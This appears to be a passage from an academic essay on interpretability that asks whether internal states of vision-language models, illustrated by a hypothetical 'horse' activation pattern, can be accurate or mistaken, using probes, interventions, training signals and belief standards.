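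Neither of those studies tested Claude, but Gurnee and colleagues did. In one experiment, they injected a pattern such as "lightning" only while Claude was reading the user's prompt. "Lightning" then became a likely word at the point in the answer where Claude had to name the thought, but not earlier. A constant push towards the word doesn't easily explain this. However, the researchers had begun Claude's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought, so the experiment shows that Claude can name an earlier state but doesn't show that it notices one unprompted.

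### Which case meets which requirement

| Requirement | Word from a lens | Verbaliser's description | Model's answer about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the form of a complete claim | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has the function of describing the state | Only in the researcher's hands | Partly | Uncertain |
| Depends on the state | Yes | Yes, with inventions | Sometimes |
| Comes from a speaker whom others can sanction | No | No | Probably not |

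The verbaliser has part of a descriptive function because its text must preserve enough information to recover the state. But garbled text can preserve that information too, so preserving it doesn't make the text true. Training a chatbot to answer correctly may give its answers generally a descriptive function. But trainers can rarely check an answer about an internal state the way they can check an answer about a picture against the picture. Models also never encounter injected concepts in training, so whatever lets them detect one must have developed for another purpose.

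The model's answer about itself comes closest to a report. It is a first-person sentence addressed to someone who asked, and for Claude it sometimes depends on the state in question. It still isn't an assertion on Butlin and Viebahn's account, because we have little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for the model. Even if the answer were a report, the state would only be its subject, just as a witness's unease is the subject of her report when she says she felt uneasy.

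A true description of a state does not make the state true. Suppose a picture shows a horse, but the model's states represent a cow. A verbaliser that describes the states as representing a cow is right about them, even though they are wrong about the picture. If it describes them as representing a horse, it is wrong about the states, even though the picture does show a horse. Whether the description fits the states and whether the states fit the picture therefore have to be checked separately.

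Something like this happened with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that Claude took the user to be a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found training examples that paired English translations of foreign messages with answers in the original language, which supported the descriptions. But the cues Claude had picked up were spurious. If a user's first language was in fact English, the verbaliser's description of Claude's state was true even though the state itself was false of the user.

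When researchers ask a model directly what it sees, they have to settle whether its answer is about the picture or about its own internal states. When the picture contains no cow, "I see a cow" is false as a claim about the picture, but it may be true if it means that the model's states represent a cow.

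## What it would take to assess an internal state for truth

Researchers can't tell whether a state fits the picture just by comparing a readout with the picture, because the tool, the label and the state can each be at fault. They also have to decide what the state means before seeing when it is active. Otherwise, they can always choose a meaning that makes the state right.

### What to settle in advance

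Researchers first have to specify which state they are assessing, which is the first item on Landau and Keren's list of what a claim about representation needs. For the horse pattern H, this means naming a layer, a set of positions, a direction in the activations and a threshold above which H counts as active. The threshold can affect the result substantially. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) counted a neuron in an image classifier as active only where its activation was in its top 0.5%. With a looser threshold, each neuron would have seemed to respond to more things.

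They should then say what would make the state accurate, without mentioning the readout. For example, they could say "H is accurate if the picture shows a horse at this position". "H is accurate if the probe's answer is correct" wouldn't do, because it is about the probe. They also need to decide whether a horse elsewhere in the picture would be enough to make H accurate, and whether H is in error if it stays inactive when there is a horse.

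Finally, they have to choose whether to compare the state with the image, the scene it depicts or the world. A state for brightness might be right about the grey pixels in an image but wrong about the white card they depict. For most vision-language models, the depicted scene is the natural choice. But if a car's software takes a horse on a poster for a horse in the road, its developers will want to count that as an error, so they should compare its states with the world.

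### Controls for the tool

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, it found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has similar problems. In its demonstration, a simple probe had some success at telling positive film reviews from negative ones, using the activations of a language model with random weights.

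A random network can preserve a lot of information about its input, so beating chance is not enough. Researchers could also apply the tool that found H to networks of the same design with random weights, and to the original network with shuffled labels. This can take as few as 20 randomised networks. If H does better than the best result from each of them, the p-value is 1/21, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

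Sparse autoencoders may need stricter controls. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder captured about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the features. The researchers then trained autoencoders on real language models while fixing some parts at random values or keeping the features' directions near random starting points. These restricted versions did almost as well as ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence for any particular feature. The results don't show that ordinary features are arbitrary, because in one restricted version the directions could still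 turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves room for real learning.

The measure of fit must also be able to detect a bad label. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron that is active for dogs and cats but not for other animals. If raters see only the pictures that activate it, "animal" looks as good a label as "pet". The researchers ran two tests on 18 measures. In one, they randomly removed half the pictures from a correct label. In the other, they added as many wrong pictures as the label had right ones. Only five measures reliably gave lower scores in both tests. They also recommend scoring a label on different pictures from those used to generate it.

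### Two readings of one state

Suppose H passes these checks and researchers test it on 1,000 new pictures, including 200 of horses and 40 of cows at dusk. H is active for 210 of the pictures: 180 of horses, 24 of cows at dusk and 6 of other things.

| Reading of H | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Horse" | 85.7% | 90% | 0.88 | 30 | 20 |
| "Horse or cow at dusk" | 97.1% | 85% | 0.91 | 6 | 36 |

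Precision is the share of H's activations that the label fits, and recall is the share of the pictures fitting the label for which H is active. F1, one of the five measures that passed both tests, combines them:

F1 = 2 × hits / (pictures that activate H + pictures that fit the label)

A hit is a picture that both fits the label and activates H. By this measure, "horse or cow at dusk" is the better label because it turns 24 errors into hits, though it also counts the 16 dusk cows that did not activate H as misses.

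To see why this can't settle what H represents, suppose we add a new group of *n* pictures to a label, and H is active for *k* of them. This adds 2*k* to the top of the fraction and *n* to the bottom, so F1 rises whenever

*k*/*n* > F1/2

For the label "horse", half the F1 score is about 44%. Adding any kind of picture that activates H more often than that will improve the fit, and H was active for 60% of the 40 dusk cows. If it had been active for only 17 of them, "horse" would have scored higher than a label that also included dusk cows. Choosing the label with the best fit therefore means counting a type of mistake as an error if it is fairly rare and as part of the meaning if it is common, which is the disjunction problem. A label that listed the 210 pictures would fit perfectly but be useless for new ones.

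Longer labels also improve the fit in practice. Mu and Andreas searched for combinations of labels joined by "and", "or" and "not". They scored each combination by intersection over union, which divides the number of places where the neuron is active and the combination fits by the number where at least one of these is true. Allowing up to ten labels instead of one raised the average score from 0.059 to 0.099. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) still uses this score for labels joined this way.

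This is reasonable if the aim is to describe when a neuron is active, which is how Oikarinen and colleagues define the goal of an explanation. But such a description doesn't necessarily include what the activity is supposed to indicate. For example, a complete description of when a smoke alarm sounds would include when someone burns toast, even though the alarm is supposed to indicate a fire.

A label containing "or" may also be a sign that the right word was unavailable. One of Mu and Andreas's neurons was labeled "cradle or autobus or fire escape", but it seemed to detect vertical rails, for which their data had no label. "Horse or cow at dusk" might similarly stand in for "large, dark, four-legged shape". Researchers could check this by examining the exceptions. If the 20 horses that failed to activate H were mostly white, and the 6 other pictures showed moose and black donkeys, the shape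 description would fit better than either label in the table.

### How the model uses H

A good fit also doesn't show that the model uses the state. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested labels that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in an older language model, GPT-2 XL. Even for the labels GPT-4 rated most highly, the neurons were active for only 64% of the texts that fit the label, and half the texts that activated them did not fit it. Interventions produced no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their labels implied.

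An obvious intervention is to add H while the model processes a picture of an empty field and see what the model describes. A description of a horse would be weak evidence for the label "horse", because "horse" would usually be the best guess even if later layers treated H as "horse or cow at dusk". Of the 204 activations that fit the wider label, 88% were for horses.

Dusk scenes could distinguish the two readings better. Suppose 20 of the 200 horses were in dusk scenes, and H was active for 18 of them. Then 24 of the 42 dusk scenes in which H was active, or 57%, would contain a cow. If the training pictures had similar proportions, and later layers treated H as covering both animals, H should make "cow" slightly more likely than "horse" in dim light. If adding H while the model processes a picture of a dim, empty field nearly always makes it describe a horse and call its young a foal, "horse"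 is the better reading.

H might still stand for "large, dark, four-legged shape", from which later layers might infer a horse. To test this, researchers could add H to a picture of a small, pale animal in the distance and ask about the animal's size and colour. If H stands for the shape, the answers should shift towards "large" and "dark". If it stands for a horse, at least the answer about colour should change little.

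Researchers should also lower H for the 24 dusk cows. If the model's answers change to "a cow", H was probably causing the errors. If the answers don't change, the model may still have been using H, because networks often have backup pathways that compensate for a missing part.

### What training favoured

If training gives states functions, as Goldstein and Levinstein argue, researchers can partly measure which responses training favoured. For each training picture, they can calculate whether slightly less activity in H would raise or lower the model's error in predicting the caption. If it would raise the error for horses but lower it for dusk cows, then training favoured H's response to horses and worked against its response to the cows, which supports counting the 24 activations as mistakes.

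If reducing H's activity would make predictions worse for both the horses and the cows, H's response to the cows was useful too. The later layers may use H to indicate either animal, or the caption writers may have mistaken the cows for horses. Researchers would have to read the captions to find out which.

The calculation describes only one moment, and the effects may be tiny near the end of training. Saved copies of the model from earlier in training would help. If they showed H's response to cows at dusk falling steadily while its response to horses stayed strong, that would suggest training was removing an error but had not yet eliminated it.

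If several readings survive all these tests, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. Some judgements about H would still be secure, because the two readings in the table agree about 960 of the 1,000 pictures and disagree only about the dusk cows. For example, if H is active for a brown sofa with no noticeable legs, it is wrong on both readings and on the description of the shape.

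### Predicting errors in new pictures

A reading is more convincing if it predicts mistakes that nobody has observed. Mu and Andreas found that a neuron that strongly promoted the answer "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the classifier changed its answer from "corridor" to "clean room". Other networks trained on the same photographs did not make this mistake, so the prediction depended on what they had learned about this network.

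Researchers could use H to predict which dusk cows the model will get wrong. Suppose the model answers "A horse" for 20 of the 24 cows that activated H, but for only 2 of the 16 that did not. Lowering H should then correct many of the 20 errors without affecting answers about well-lit horses. If the model were wrong equally often in both groups, H would not explain its answers, even if H was inaccurate.

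They should then repeat the test on new kinds of pictures. If a child succeeds at Geiger and colleagues' matching task with faces but fails with arrows, the internal state that seemed to represent sameness does so only within a limited domain. Likewise, H might represent horses only in outdoor photographs. Geiger and colleagues also cite evidence that finding the variables a language model uses for a task helps predict how it will handle variants, such as a change of currency when the task is to check whether a price lies between two limits.

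### Standards for belief, applied to vision

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four standards that a state in a text-only language model should meet to count as something like a belief. Each standard can be met to a degree, and none is sufficient on its own.

*Accuracy* requires that the decoded beliefs be mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success. On its own, this standard is easy to meet by accident. Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that had distinguished true from false statements of common facts with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

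*Coherence* requires that beliefs fit together. A model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. But a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could also be coherent. *Uniformity* requires that the same decoding method work across subjects, from cities to numbers. *Use* requires that the model rely on the state as one relies on a belief. This is hard to test because true beliefs help both a model that aims to deceive and one that aims to be truthful, and the two will behave differently.

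The accuracy criterion applies to visual states almost unchanged. Before researchers call H wrong about dim pictures, they should show that it is usually right about clear ones. The use criterion also applies, and is easier to test, because the question "What animal is in the picture?" has a known right answer and researchers can predict how changing H should affect the network's answer.

Coherence applies only partly to image states. If they are more like maps than sentences, they may have no negations to check. Researchers could instead flip a photograph left to right and see whether the states at each position change accordingly, or check whether states for "horse" and "cow" are both strong over the same animal. Uniformity matters least. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement, which makes a representation useful to the people studying it. If a model used one pattern for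 horses in photographs and another for horses in drawings, researchers would need two probes, but either pattern could still misrepresent a cow as a horse.

### Four statuses

The results of such an assessment can support four different claims about a state.

| Status | What it requires | How to test it | Error it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information carrier | The state varies with some property | Decode the property from new pictures and compare the result with controls | None in the state itself, though a person may draw a false conclusion from it |
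| Instrument reading | People use the state as a sign of the property and set a standard for it | Calibrate it under the conditions in which people will rely on it | A wrong reading by the users' standard |
| Representation with accuracy conditions | The state has the function of indicating the property, and the model uses it accordingly | Intervene, examine the training and predict errors in new pictures | Misrepresentation, even if nobody reads the state |
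| Report | A speaker puts forward a claim for which others can hold it to account | See whether the source distinguishes asserting from supposing, can defend or withdraw the claim, and has something to lose if others stop believing it | A false assertion, or a lie |

H's fit to the pictures shows only that H carries information. The interventions and the evidence from training could show that H is also a representation, but passing these tests would not make it a report. The line between an instrument reading and a representation is less clear. Chalmers, for example, is willing to say that a thermostat represents the temperature.

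A state can also have two of these statuses at once, each with a different standard. If a railway company uses H to warn drivers of large animals on the track, H's activation for a cow at dusk is correct by the company's standard. But if H's function in the model is to indicate horses, the same activation misrepresents the cow.

### Whether reliability is enough

An engineer might object that only reliability matters, so if H is right often enough for some purpose, it makes no difference whether its errors are misrepresentations.

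This is true for some decisions. A team that wants to sort a photo library can decide whether to use H by considering how much 30 false alarms and 20 misses would matter. Baker and colleagues point out that developers who adapt a trained model to a new task need its states to contain the right information in a usable form, whatever the original model did with it. Herrmann and Levinstein also accept that people can sometimes trust a system without examining its internal states, for instance if it gives reliable estimates of its uncertainty.

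But a reliability measurement applies only to the mix of pictures used to make it. If the same camera hung above a dairy farm and photographed 400 cows at dusk instead of 40, and H's error rate stayed the same, H's precision for horses would fall from 85.7% to about 42%. To anticipate this drop, the engineer has to know what activates H but doesn't have to decide whether the activations are false, since both readings in the table lead to the same prediction.

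The status of H matters more for repairs. If H misrepresents dusk cows as horses, developers should change how the earlier layers produce H, perhaps by adding captioned pictures of cows at dusk. If H correctly indicates a large, dark, four-legged shape, changing it could damage a useful state. The later layers need to make better use of other evidence, such as horns. If H only carries information that the model ignores, changing it will not correct any answers. If the image states are accurate but have little influence on the answer, as in the lamp study, retraining the vision encoder would waste effort.

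The engineer could describe all of this without the word "false" by saying which change would correct the most answers with the fewest side effects. This would often lead to the same repair, but not always, because two changes can work equally well on the available pictures and differ on new ones. To choose between them, the engineer would need to know what each part of the network is supposed to do, which also determines whether its states are accurate.

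Whether an internal state can be true or false also matters for monitoring. Suppose a company wants an alarm whenever a model's answer contradicts its own evidence. To monitor answers about horses, for example, the company needs to find a state that the model uses as a sign of a horse. A probe that reliably detects horses may rely on information the model never uses, and the alarm would then also sound when the model has only failed to use that information.
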